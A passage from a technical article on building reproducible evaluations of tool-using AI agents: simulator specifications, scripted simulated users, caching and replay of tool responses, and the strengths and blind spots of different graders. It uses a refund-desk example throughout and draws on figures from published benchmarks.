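A program should apply the changes. In StateGen, one language model writes the tool's response and another rewrites the state to match. If the second model leaves the automatic email out of the state, later responses will be consistent with that mistake. Khedar and colleagues claim that their design eliminates the main class of invented results, and cite an average score of 9.66 out of 10 from a language-model judge. But the judge assessed whether the agent had invented tool calls, parameters or results, so the score doesn't directly measure the simulator.

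Some systems keep no shared state. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes Snowglobe, which tests customer-service agents by answering each tool call from a partial state and a set of consistency rules. It is designed to let whole conversations run, and explicitly not to test the tools. A grader checking whether order 1042 has a refund would have no database to look in.

### What the checks miss

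Gecko's rule-based check caught every error in names and types in its test. Its language-model check, which looks for arguments that have the right type but make no sense (such as a company's name where the tool needs a stock ticker), caught only 63% to 71% of errors, depending on the model. Those were older models, and newer ones may do better.

The same problem arises with the simulator's output. Saban and colleagues found that several models returned valid data in at least 99% of the cases that required it, so most of their failures were well-formed responses with the wrong facts. Across the benchmark, 53% of failed answers had at least one wrong value. A schema can reject a refund of "eighty" because it isn't a number, but it will accept a refund of 8 dollars when the correct amount is 80.

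Omissions are harder to notice because an empty list of changes is valid. Liu and colleagues looked at failures on calls that required three or more changes. Where the call should have created something new, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of cases. One call, to return a piece of equipment, should have updated four fields and added a log entry. Five of the models whose answers the paper describes made mistakes in the four fields and left out the log entry. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right but gave the log entry an identifier that didn't match.

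The automatic email at the refund desk is this kind of side effect. The program can detect a missing email if the specification lists required changes as well as permitted ones. Here, the specification would require every successful refund to add one refund record and one email.

Invented refusals also pass a simple check. If the simulator returns `window_closed` on day nine of a 30-day window, the check passes because the error code is on the list and the state hasn't changed. To catch the mistake, the program has to compare the dates itself, which makes the model's answer unnecessary. Writing complete checks for a tool with definite rules amounts to writing the tool in code, so the simulator only has to produce free text, such as the supplier's reply.

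Free text can still introduce new facts. The supplier might write that the shop has extended its refund window to 60 days, and the state would not record the change. The simulator can be given a list of the facts the supplier knows and instructed to add no others, but a program can't easily check whether it has followed that instruction. A second language model could check the text, but it would probably miss some cases.

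### A script for the simulated user

The simulated user needs a specification too. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, cites a finding from τ²-bench that simulated users with the older τ-bench design made errors in 40% to 47% of conversations. The error rate was 16% in a new telecom domain, where the user had less freedom. τ²-bench attributes the lower rate to these restrictions, though the domains also differed.

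A script for the refund desk's customer could look like this:

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening message, word for word | "Hi, I'd like my money back for something I ordered." |
| What she wants | The full 80 dollars for order 1042 |
| What she tells only when asked | The order number, her email address, and the reason (wrong size) |
| What she doesn't know | The shop's rules, and whether a refund has gone through |
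| What she never concedes | She won't take less than 80 dollars, store credit or an exchange |
| Any other question of fact | "I don't know, sorry." |
| Any other offer | "No thanks, I'd just like the refund." |
| When she leaves | The agent tells her it has issued the refund, or refuses for the second time, or sends its twelfth message |

The opening message is fixed because a chatty opening could reveal the order number. Thinkingbox also separates its users' opening requests from their other facts. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of agents in finance, separates who the user is from what the user wants. An evaluator can then make the customer blunt or polite without changing what she knows.

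A simulated user can withhold too much. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulated users, counts it as a failure if the user doesn't answer a direct question when it knows the answer and is allowed to give it. The MultiVerse user may also correct a wrong value that the agent states, as long as the agent can still change the action. That seems sensible for the refund desk, because a real customer would object to "I'll refund order 1024" without waiting for a question.

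The script needs separate replies for questions and offers because one fallback can't safely cover both. Chen and colleagues' simulated user answers unlisted questions by telling the agent to find out or decide for itself. This works when the agent can find the answer with its tools, but if the agent asks "Shall I give you store credit instead?", "decide for yourself" sounds like permission. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of command-line agents, forbids its simulated user from approving any choice the script doesn't cover. The user also can't change the goal, act for the agent or claim knowledge of the environment that a user couldn't have. When a question has no scripted answer, the prompt in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) tells the simulated user to say it doesn't have the information.

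The end of the conversation affects the score because an agent can't finish its work after the customer has left. In FINCOSMOS, the simulated user may close the session only when every core goal is met, and must cite the messages or files that show it. This prevents an early exit, but without a turn limit, the session would never end if the agent never met the goals. The refund desk also needs an ending for refusals, since in some versions the order may be too old to refund. The customer can't see the database, so she takes the agent's word that the refund has gone through, and the test of success can check it afterwards.

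Simulated users break scripts, so an evaluation has to check whether they followed them. RealCLI's user keeps a record of what it has done, and a program audits this record against the script. FINCOSMOS uses the user's messages to measure whether the user revealed information according to the rules.

### The refund desk before and after

The old specification had four gaps. Each now has a value that the shop can replace with its own:

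| Before | After |
|---|---|
| No current date | The clock stays at 09:00 UTC on 10 March 2026 |
| No refund window | 30 days after delivery, with day 30 included |
| Nothing about partial refunds | The desk refuses any amount other than the full price |
| Nothing about automatic emails | Every successful refund sends the customer one email |

The starting state, written as data, is short:

```
clock:     2026-03-10 09:00 UTC
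settings:  refund_window_days: 30
           partial_refunds: no
           email_on_refund: yes
customers: C-7: {name: Dana Reyes, email: dana@example.com}
orders:    1042: {customer: C-7, price: 80.00,
                  delivered: 2026-03-01, refunded: 0.00}
refunds:   none
outbox:    none
next_ids:  {refund: R-1, email: M-1}
```

A fuller desk would have a few more orders, so that an agent could refund the wrong one. The specification then defines each tool. For `issue_refund` it looks like this:

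| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inputs | An order number (integer) and an amount in dollars (two decimals, above zero); anything else returns `invalid_input` |
| Preconditions, in this order | The order exists, or `order_not_found`; it has no refund yet, or `already_refunded`; the window is open, or `window_closed`; the amount equals the price, or `partial_refund_not_allowed` |
| State changes | Set `refunded` to the amount; add a refund with the next identifier and the clock's time; add an email to the outbox with a fixed text |
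| Output | `status: ok`, the refund's identifier and the amount |
| Errors | `status: error` and the code, with no change to the state |

`get_order` returns the order's fields and changes nothing. `send_email` adds a message to the outbox and returns its identifier. Any call that no definition covers returns `unsupported`.

The remaining choice is how much of this the agent sees. If the agent's instructions include the refund rules, the task tests whether it follows them. If they don't, the agent has to learn the rules from the desk's errors, which is a different and harder task. Either can be reasonable, but every agent in a comparison needs the same instructions.

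The evaluator should then check that the user's script agrees with the application's data and that the task can be solved. StateGen's programs compare the user's facts with the system's, because a model-written scenario might have a customer dispute a charge that isn't in the database. In the refund desk example, the order number in Dana's script must match an order in the data. *World State Generator* also proves that the goal is reachable before any agent starts. Chen and colleagues run a written solution for each task, with the user's scripted answers filled in. For the refund desk, the solution is a call to `issue_refund(1042, 80)` followed by a message to Dana.

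### Testing for remaining gaps

People who write a specification can easily miss what it leaves out, because they fill the gaps from their own knowledge as they read it. A simple test for gaps is to send the simulator the same call in the same state many times and compare the responses. Each repeat should start from a fresh copy of the state, so that earlier calls don't affect later ones. The simulator should run at an ordinary temperature even if the evaluation will use zero, because at temperature zero the model may fill a gap the same way every time, which would hide it.

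A program then compares the responses and the resulting states field by field, and a person sorts the differences into wording, harmless facts and facts that alter the outcome. Suppose an evaluator sends `issue_refund(1042, 80)` to a simulator 50 times under the old specification, with these invented results:

| Field | Results of 50 calls (invented) | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 34 paid, 16 refused | Alters the outcome |
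| Automatic email | Sent with 19 of the 34 payments | Alters the outcome if duplicate emails count |
| Days until the money arrives | "3 to 5" in 22 payments, "5 to 7" in 12 | Harmless fact |
| Refund identifier | 34 different ones | Harmless fact |
| Message text | 50 different versions | Wording |

The reasons for the refusals show what the specification is missing. If 11 of the 16 refusals cite a closed window, the specification needs a date and a window. If the simulator asks for a receipt in the other five, it has invented a rule, and the specification needs a complete list of reasons for refusal.

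Whether a fact can be safely left out of the specification depends on the task. An arrival time, for example, matters only when a customer asks about it and the grader checks the answer. To test whether a fact matters, the evaluator can change its value and see whether the right next action or the verdict changes.

Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with the new specification, still using a simulator that works from a prompt alone. All 50 calls complete the payment, but only 47 record the email. The new specification requires the email, so the three omissions are simulator errors rather than gaps in the specification. Adding more detail may not help, so the evaluator should add a check for the email or write the tool in code.

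Fifty repeats will catch common differences but can easily miss rare ones. If a variant has probability p, the chance that n calls all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A variant that appears in 5% of calls has about an 8% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. For a variant that appears in 1% of calls, that chance is 61%, and the evaluator would need about 300 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rare variants can matter in long runs. Hu and colleagues' tasks average about 16 tool calls, and if each call had an independent 1% chance of an odd response, about 15% of runs would contain at least one.

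The choice of calls matters as much as the number of repeats. Repeating a request for 80 dollars will never show that the old specification has no rule on partial refunds. For each tool, the test should include a valid call, a call that triggers each error, and a few calls that the specification doesn't define. It should also start from states in the middle of a run, such as the one just after a refund. If the simulator receives the conversation as well as the state, the evaluator should try different conversations that lead to the same state, since the order of earlier questions can change the answers.

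Responses can agree perfectly and still be wrong. A simulator that always refuses on day nine would pass the comparison even if it should accept, so someone should work out the correct response to each test call by hand. Agreement can also hide a gap in the specification, because one model may fill it the same way every time, such as by always using a 30-day window. Running the test with two different models makes the gap more likely to show, since the second might use 14 days.

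The same test works on the simulated customer. The evaluator can send "Would you accept 40 dollars instead?" 50 times from the same point in the conversation. The replies may differ in wording, but a single "yes" contradicts the script and changes what the agent has to do.

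## Storing, reusing and replaying responses

Even a careful specification leaves some responses open. An agent at the refund desk may ask a supplier why a product broke, and nobody can write out every possible reply in advance. The evaluator can still give each question only one answer by having a program store the simulator's first response and return it whenever a later run makes the same call. This store is called a *cache*. It also helps with real services, which may change or disappear between runs.

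### StableToolBench and its successor

ToolBench, an older benchmark, has agents call thousands of public web services. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested those services and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. About a quarter of all the calls failed because ToolBench had made errors in processing the services' documentation, so the services themselves had decayed less than this figure suggests. Still, one agent's pass rate on a group of tasks fell from 57% in ToolBench's report to 34% in a rerun. Some of that drop may come from ToolBench's grader, whose judgements of which tasks were solvable also changed between runs.

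Guo and colleagues put a server between the agent and the services. It handles each call in up to four steps:

1. The server looks for the call in its cache, under a *key* made of the service's category, the tool, the function and the arguments. If it finds the call, it returns the stored response.
2. Otherwise it tries the real service.
3. If the real service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the documentation and up to five stored calls as examples.
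4. The server stores the new response, whether real or simulated.

To test the server, the researchers disabled up to half of the working tools. Scores fell a lot without the server but hardly changed with it. *SEAL*, another testbed, also pairs a GPT-4 simulator with a cache.

However, the simulator was biased toward successful responses. Its prompt required GPT-4 to leave the error field empty and always return useful content, so a mistaken call could get a plausible answer. Human reviewers found it hard to tell simulated responses from real ones, but realistic responses can still mislead an agent.

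*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with MirrorAPI, a small model (7 billion parameters) trained on about 95,000 requests and responses, most of them from real services. Evaluators can download it and keep it unchanged, whereas OpenAI can alter or withdraw GPT-4. The training data included about 10,000 failed calls, so the model also learned when to return an error.

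The researchers compared MirrorAPI's responses with real ones using BLEU, which scores how closely the wording of two texts matches from 0 to 100. On failed calls to services MirrorAPI had not trained on, it scored 89.9 and GPT-4o scored 10.7. On successful calls to those services, GPT-4o scored 13.4 and MirrorAPI only 35.6, which is unsurprising because a service's documentation doesn't contain its data. On 158 tasks, agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real services, and much lower when GPT-4o simulated them.

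A second version, trained further on StableToolBench's cache, scored 84.9 on 200 entries held back from training, up from 27.1. Its output was close to the real text but not identical. A cache returns exactly the same text every time, so it is still worth checking before calling even a well-trained simulator.

### Calls that mean the same

A cache that uses exact keys treats two calls as separate even if they differ only trivially, as when one agent sends an amount as 80 and another sends it as 80.00.

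*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a system for training agents in which the simulator matches new calls to earlier ones. SynthAgent keeps a table of past calls and responses for each task and puts the whole table in the simulator's prompt. When a call arrives, the simulator looks for an earlier call that means the same and repeats its response. If there is none, it writes a new response and adds it to the table. The simulator matches and responds in one step, so matching needs no extra model call.

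The table fits in the prompt because each task has its own small set of tools, about four on average. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, but the average was 30.1.

During training, an agent attempts the same task many times and learns from the attempts that score higher. If the same call in the same state works in one attempt and fails in another, training may reward the call in the first and punish it in the second. Evaluators also need consistent responses, because a difference in score should come from what the agents did.

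Matching by meaning can also treat different calls as the same. A simulator might match an email saying "Your refund is on its way" with one saying "Your refund is on its way once we receive the shoes", even though the second makes the refund conditional. For numbers, dates and identifiers, it is safer to have code convert every argument to a standard form before the lookup, so that only free text needs to be matched by meaning.

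### A read after a write

A cache key made only of the tool and its arguments ignores the environment's state. Suppose an agent looks up order 1042, refunds it and looks it up again. The second lookup has the same key as the first, so the cache returns the old record, which doesn't show the refund. Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, give the example of a coding agent that reads a file, changes it and then gets the old text when it reads the file again.

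At the refund desk, the agent would probably try the refund again. The cache would then return the stored confirmation instead of the `already_refunded` error that the specification requires.

The repair is to add a *hash* of the state to the key. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and different data almost always gives a different one. With invented hashes, the four calls look like this:

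| Call | Hash of the state before the call | Response without the hash in the key | Response with the hash in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order(1042)` | a41f | Refunded: 0.00 | Refunded: 0.00 |
| `issue_refund(1042, 80)` | a41f | Refund R-1 issued | Refund R-1 issued |
| `get_order(1042)` | 7c02 | Refunded: 0.00 (wrong) | Refunded: 80.00 |
| `issue_refund(1042, 80)` | 7c02 | Refund R-1 issued (wrong) | `already_refunded` |

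Each entry must also store how the call changes the state. If the cache returned only the confirmation in the second row, the hash would stay at a41f and the next lookup would be wrong again. A complete entry therefore records the response and new state for a given state and call, so the cache is a partial table of the transition rule.

Hashing the whole state is stricter than necessary. If the agent emails the customer, the outbox changes, and the next `get_order` call misses the cache even though the order is the same. The program can instead hash only the records that a tool reads. `get_order` reads only the order, while `issue_refund` reads the order, the customer, the shop's settings, the clock and the next identifiers. If the evaluator leaves out a record that the tool reads, the cache will return stale responses again.

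The evaluator often can't see the state of a real service. Kumar and colleagues' cache identifies the state by the calls that led to it, and reuses a response only if the run's earlier calls match a stored sequence. It can ignore calls marked as read-only, because they cannot change the state. Reuse is safe if the environment is deterministic and starts in the same state, but this method finds fewer matches than hashing the state would. For example, two agents that refund the same two orders in opposite sequence may end up with equivalent records but share no cache entries.

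### New agents make new calls

A cache covers the calls that earlier agents made, and a new agent may make others. Guo and colleagues measured this by running eight agents with three frozen versions of StableToolBench's cache. The table gives the share of calls that each version could answer:

| Agents | First version (about 28,000 entries) | Middle version (about 151,000) | Final version (about 165,000) |
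|---|---|---|---|
| Four whose earlier runs had helped fill the cache | 12% | 35–36% | 97% |
| Four with newer models | 11–12% | 35% | 76–91% |

The number of entries is a poor guide to coverage. The middle version had 91.6% of the final version's entries but covered only about 35% of calls. The last entries presumably came from runs on the same test tasks, which would explain why they raised coverage so much.

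Among the newer agents, the final version of the cache contained responses to only 76% and 78% of the calls made by the two that went back and tried alternative routes, and 88% and 91% of those made by the two that didn't. Agents that explore more therefore rely more on the simulator.

Differences in cache coverage compound over a run. If misses are independent, a run of ten calls has a 74% chance of having no misses when the cache answers 97% of calls, but only a 6% chance when it answers 76%. Real misses probably cluster in some runs, so more runs would have none than under independence.

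### A cache that grows during testing

StableToolBench's server keeps adding responses to its cache as people test new agents, which improves coverage but changes the benchmark. Suppose a simulated refund desk has no specified refund window and its cache starts empty. Agent A is tested first and calls `get_policy`, and the simulator generates a 14-day window. The server stores that response, so every later agent also gets 14 days. If Agent B had been tested first, the window might have been 30 days for all of them.

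Giving every agent the same world is a good idea and has statistical advantages, but the choice of world shouldn't depend on which agent ran first. Agent A also ran with a nearly empty cache and Agent B with a fuller one. If the team tests Agent A again a month later, the agent will get a different mix of stored and new responses.

A cache can also preserve contradictions. The simulator might answer `get_policy` with a 14-day refund window, then refuse a refund on day nine because the window has closed. The cache stores responses rather than facts, so it would keep both answers, and they would mislead every later agent in the same way. If a simulator invents a fact that affects the outcome, the evaluator should add that fact to the specification and regenerate every response that depends on it.

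Caches built for speed also let entries expire. *ToolCaching* (2026) recommends that entries expire as their information ages, which may take weeks for an encyclopedia article and seconds for a financial price. In an evaluation, an expired entry would change the environment between runs, so test entries should never expire. The frozen clock in the specification keeps them from looking out of date.

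### Fill, freeze, version and publish

Comparable runs require the same call in the same state to have the same result, whichever agent makes it and whenever the run takes place. For a cache, this leads to the following procedure:

1. **Fill it before the scored runs.** Run the written solution and several different agents, so that the entries don't reflect one agent's habits. Then check the entries for errors and contradictions.
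2. **Freeze it.** Scored runs may read the cache but not add to it. A simulator with fixed settings answers missed calls, and a program keeps those answers for the rest of that run only.
3. **Give it a version number and publish it,** so that other teams can use the same entries and know which scores belong together.
4. **Report the share of calls that missed,** separately for each agent.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of agents that plan group trips, follows part of this procedure. When a call isn't in the cache, a model writes a response based on the eight most similar stored calls. The program saves this response in a separate file, so the main cache contains only real responses. The researchers can later send the uncached calls to the real services and add the results to the main cache, which then counts as a new version.

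The evaluator should also count the runs with at least one miss, because that count gives an upper bound on how much misses could affect the scores. Suppose 3% of Agent A's runs and 8% of Agent B's contain a miss. Even if every one of those runs got the wrong verdict, the gap between the two scores would change by at most 11 points, so a 15-point lead would hold but a 5-point lead might not. The real effect is probably much smaller.

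### Clean responses and planned failures

Stored responses tend to be more complete than live ones. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of agents that use maps, compared live tools with cached or simulated responses on 100 tasks. Results were broadly similar for both model settings tested, but slightly better with the stored responses. *MapSatisfyBench* attributes the difference to live services sometimes returning empty or incomplete results.

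An advantage like this is harmless if every agent benefits equally, but some may benefit more than others. In the MirrorAPI experiments, agents that could go back and retry had a smaller lead than Guo and colleagues expected. The researchers suggest that retrying helps less when fewer services fail. A cache that removes failures can therefore hide an agent's ability to recover from them, which matters in real use.

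If a cache stores a temporary failure, such as the message "temporarily unavailable", every retry gets the same message and the service never appears to recover. It is better to leave temporary failures out of the cache and add them to the simulation on purpose.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has an experimental feature that simulates tool responses. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, an evaluator can make a chosen tool fail with a set probability, such as 30%, and fix the random draws with a seed. The software first checks for a planned failure, and if there is none, a model writes the response. Any tool missing from the configuration runs for real, so an evaluator who forgets to list `issue_refund` could issue real refunds.

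### Replaying a run and restarting from a saved state

People also use "replay" for two methods that differ from a cache:

| Method | What the evaluator stores | What happens when the agent makes a new call |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Responses from many runs, found by state and call | A simulator or the real service has to answer |
| Replay of a recorded run | The responses from one run, in order | The recording has no valid response |
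| Restart from a saved state | Everything in the application at one moment | The application answers as usual |

A recorded run is useful for studying what happened or testing a change to one part of the system. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents after changes, can return every recorded response without calling a model, and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. It can also run chosen parts live, so a developer can, for example, test a new version of a tool while the model's responses still come from the recording. Chronicle finds each response by the component's name and how many times it has run, such as the agent's second model call, instead of by its position in the whole run.

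*NovaFabric* (2026) records agents' runs and can rerun a program with the stored model and tool responses. It does not guarantee that a hosted model's output can be reproduced, because the model may have changed since the recording. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition, without rerunning anything.

An evaluator needs a saved state to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At the refund desk, the evaluator could save the state just after `get_order`, then let one copy of the agent request the refund and another email the customer first. The desk can respond to both actions, but a recording of the first copy's run has no response to the email.

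A saved state has to include everything that can affect later calls, and a database may not contain all of it. Liu and Lu rebuilt the final state of one AppWorld run in two ways, with matching database records. The run had logged in 20 times. In one version, every login had produced the same access token, and in the other, each had produced a different one. From both states, they ran a program that logged out and then tried to use the first token. Logging out cancels only the current token, so the first token stopped working in the version where all the logins shared it and still worked in the other. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases didn't reveal the difference. This was a single case, but random-number generators and open sessions can cause the same problem elsewhere.

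In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how imperfect replay affects training. Their method trains agents that repair software. It restores up to four points in each run, tries a different action at each, and judges the original action by the difference in final results.

The researchers first checked for unreliable tasks by running each reference solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders. They excluded 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from another, though three runs can still miss a test that fails only occasionally. They also froze the software packages that tasks could install and replayed recorded web responses, excluding any task whose requests didn't match the recording.

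They then made the replay worse on purpose, by replacing the output of some replayed steps with output drawn from recorded reruns:

| Replayed steps with resampled output | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% |
| 5% | 35.6% |
| 10% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary training, without this method | 33.4% |

Training therefore seems to tolerate a moderate amount of replay noise. But each figure comes from one training run, and success rates in the study's longer experiments typically varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so the first drop could be chance. The added errors also had little bias towards any particular result. Trying two alternative actions at each point instead of one recovered about half a point, but averaging over more actions can't correct a replay that always errs in the same direction. In a comparison of agents, such an error could consistently favour one of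 them.

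## Fixing the objective and the test of success

Two identical runs can receive different scores even if the evaluator freezes every record and response at the refund desk. Suppose the date in the simulation is 20 April, and the 30-day refund window for order 1042 closed on 31 March. The agent looks up the order, tells Dana it is too late for a refund, and changes nothing. A grader that checks for an 80-dollar refund will fail this run, while one that checks whether the agent followed the shop's rules will pass it. Two teams that use different graders are in effect setting their agents different tasks.

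### What an objective has to settle

The objective has to include the exact wording of the instruction, because a small omission can force the agent to guess. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a task that leaves out a file path which the grader later assumes. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report a similar fault in the original. A customer has several payment cards, and the instructions don't specify which one to use. The agent has to pick one, and it passes only if its choice matches the reference solution.

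The objective also has to list every final state that counts as success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a checklist for people who write agent tests, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) add that the grader should also check records unrelated to the task. Otherwise an agent could refund order 1042 correctly, refund a stranger's order as well, and pass.

Limits on steps, time and cost belong in the objective because they can decide which agent wins. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus-2, a baseline program. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed 32 times the usual time. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, namely what an agent finishes before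 a deadline and what it can solve eventually.

The stopping rule has to cover runs that end abnormally. τ-bench treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retries them up to three times, and leaves the run out of the average if the fault persists. Yano and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When they counted such faults as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while the strongest models' scores hardly changed.

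Finally, the objective should record what the agent knows about the test of success. The agent doesn't need to see the test, but it should know every rule it could break. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and in 57% of those tasks the instruction didn't match the test.

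### An objective for the refund desk

The agent's instruction could read as follows, with the date filled in from the desk's clock:

```
You staff the refund desk of an online shop. Today is {date}.
The shop refunds the full price of an order up to and including
day 30 after delivery. It gives no partial refunds.
It emails the customer automatically when a refund goes through,
so send no other email.
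If you cannot give a refund, tell the customer why.
You have 12 messages, 20 tool calls and 10 minutes.
```

The date has to be in the instruction because none of the desk's three tools returns it. The test of success then depends on whether the window is open:

| Part of the test | Window open (10 March) | Window closed (20 April) |
|---|---|---|
| Final records | Order 1042 shows 80.00 refunded, with one new refund and one automatic email | Exactly as at the start |
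| What Dana hears | The refund has gone through | She can't have a refund, because the window has closed |
| What the agent must have checked | Nothing further | It has read order 1042 or received the error `window_closed` |
| Forbidden | Any other change to the records, apart from the identifier counters | Any change to the records, or a promise of a refund |

When the refund window has closed, the agent therefore succeeds fully if it refuses and explains why. It fails if it says nothing or refuses without giving a reason. It must also have looked at the order or tried the refund, since otherwise it could pass by refusing everyone. Another shop might prefer an agent that passes such cases to a manager. Either rule works if the evaluator chooses it before the first run.

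The run stops when Dana leaves, when the agent reaches a limit, or when it has used one dollar of computing. The grader then judges the run as it stands. An empty reply counts as a message. If the environment fails, the evaluator discards the run and repeats it.

### ToolBench's changing tasks

ToolBench left its grader to decide after each run what the task was. Its pass rate depended on GPT-3.5's judgements of whether the task was solvable and whether the agent's answer solved it. A task judged unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent did.

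In their 2024 analysis, Guo and colleagues ran the same 200 tasks three times with chain-of-thought, where the agent works straight through a task, and three times with depth-first search, where it can go back and try another route.

| Method and run | Tasks judged solvable | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged to solve the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, run 1 | 168 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
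| Chain-of-thought, run 2 | 165 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Chain-of-thought, run 3 | 151 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Depth-first search, run 1 | 116 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Depth-first search, run 2 | 122 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Depth-first search, run 3 | 132 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

(The judge was unsure about the remaining tasks.)

In the first run of each method, depth-first search solved two fewer tasks but had a pass rate 17.5 points higher. The judge had called 45 more of its tasks unsolvable, and counting those as passes adds 22.5 points, more than the whole difference. This account is rough because the published counts don't quite reproduce the pass rates, but anyone who compared only the pass rates would have concluded that depth-first search was far better at these tasks, when the two methods solved about the same number.

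Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was too weak to be the judge. That would explain why the number of solvable tasks changed from run to run, but not why all three counts for depth-first search are lower than all three for chain-of-thought. Something about the depth-first runs, perhaps their longer record of failed attempts, seems to have made the judge less likely to rate tasks as solvable.

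The repair was to settle the question once, before testing any agent. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 voted on all 1,100 of ToolBench's test tasks, and Guo and colleagues kept the 765 that the vote found solvable. GPT-4 Turbo then judged only the answers. (Even this rule can be read in two ways. A task needed the votes of "more than two models", which with three voters means all of them, but the researchers may have meant at least two.)

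On 100 tasks that people had labelled, the voters were right 71% to 82% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5, so some impossible tasks probably remain. Because the task set is fixed, these lower every agent's score equally and don't change the ranking, as unearned passes that vary between runs can.

### Four kinds of grader

Graders make mistakes even when the task is fixed. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. The error rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where programs do much of the checking, to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, where a language model judges the runs. The audit used only one agent per benchmark, so the rates could differ for other agents.

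Each kind of grader has its own blind spots, which the refund desk can illustrate:

| Grader | How it decides | A mistake it could make at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final state | Compares the records with the allowed final states | Passes an agent that ignores Dana after the window has closed |
| Required milestones | Looks for certain events in an allowed order | Fails a correct refund because the agent skipped `get_order` |
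| Written rubric applied by a model | Answers set questions about the run | Believes "your refund is on its way" when no refund exists |
| Holistic judgement | A model or person decides whether the run went well | Passes a polite refusal in one run and fails it in another |

**Final states.** τ-bench runs a reference sequence of calls and compares the resulting database with the one the agent leaves. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same method and acknowledges that it overlooks efficiency, intermediate steps and the quality of the conversation. A bigger problem is that an agent can pass by doing nothing when the right outcome is no change. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed all of them and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

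The weakness was still there more than a year later, when Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench (*Veritas*, 2026). On 24 airline tasks, the database comparison couldn't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing, and 23 of those tasks had no other check. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected an idle agent but accepted at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. It caught only 53% of such near-misses on average.

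τ-bench also searches the agent's messages for required text, which works only if the text is right. In one case from Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars. The grader wanted "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the run even though the database and all five expected calls were correct.

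**Milestones.** Lu and colleagues grade ToolSandbox by events that must happen and "minefields" that must not. When mobile service is off and the user wants to send a text, for example, the agent has to switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before sending the message. The grader finds the best match between the run and these events, and the score is

score = M₊ × I(M₋ = 0)

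where M₊ is the average match with the required events, from 0 to 1, M₋ is the match with the forbidden ones, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A single forbidden event therefore cancels all the credit. This is a good way to grade impossible tasks, because the grader can penalise an agent for inventing a missing value. The drawback is that every required step rules out the routes that skip it.

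Requiring changes to the records is safer than requiring lookups. *SABER* (2025) found that on τ-bench's airline tasks, each additional deviation from the expected state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. This result is partly built in, since τ-bench defines success by the database, but it still suggests that a grader can let agents look things up in their own way.

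**Rubrics.** A model with a written rubric can judge things that code can't, such as whether Dana got a clear reason. It is less reliable with facts and numbers. MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, instructs its judge to accept values within 5% of the right one, which a line of code could check without error. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge values that were 4% off, it wrongly rejected them on 100 of 500 tasks. It also wrongly accepted values that were 6% off on 40 tasks.

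The rubric must also stay the same between runs. LiveMCPBench's default grader uses a model to write new criteria each time it grades a task, so it can judge the same behaviour more strictly in one run than in another. Its score for one agent ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 reruns, although some of that variation came from the agent.

A holistic judge, which has no fixed criteria, is the most likely to recognise a good solution that nobody planned for. Its verdicts are also the hardest to reproduce, because it decides what counts as success separately for each run. On 50 ToolBench answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 74% of the time about whether the answer solved the task. Newer judges should do better, though Bloom's results depended heavily on which model was the judge.

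For most tasks with records, it is best to have a program check the facts first and a model judge only what remains. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark this way, and its model can't overrule a failed check of the state. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. The tasks and most of the agents differed from those in the audit, so the improvement over other benchmarks is uncertain. At the refund desk, a program would check the records and the calls, and a model would judge only whether the agent told Dana the correct outcome and, if it refused, the correct reason.

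### Checking that the task can be solved

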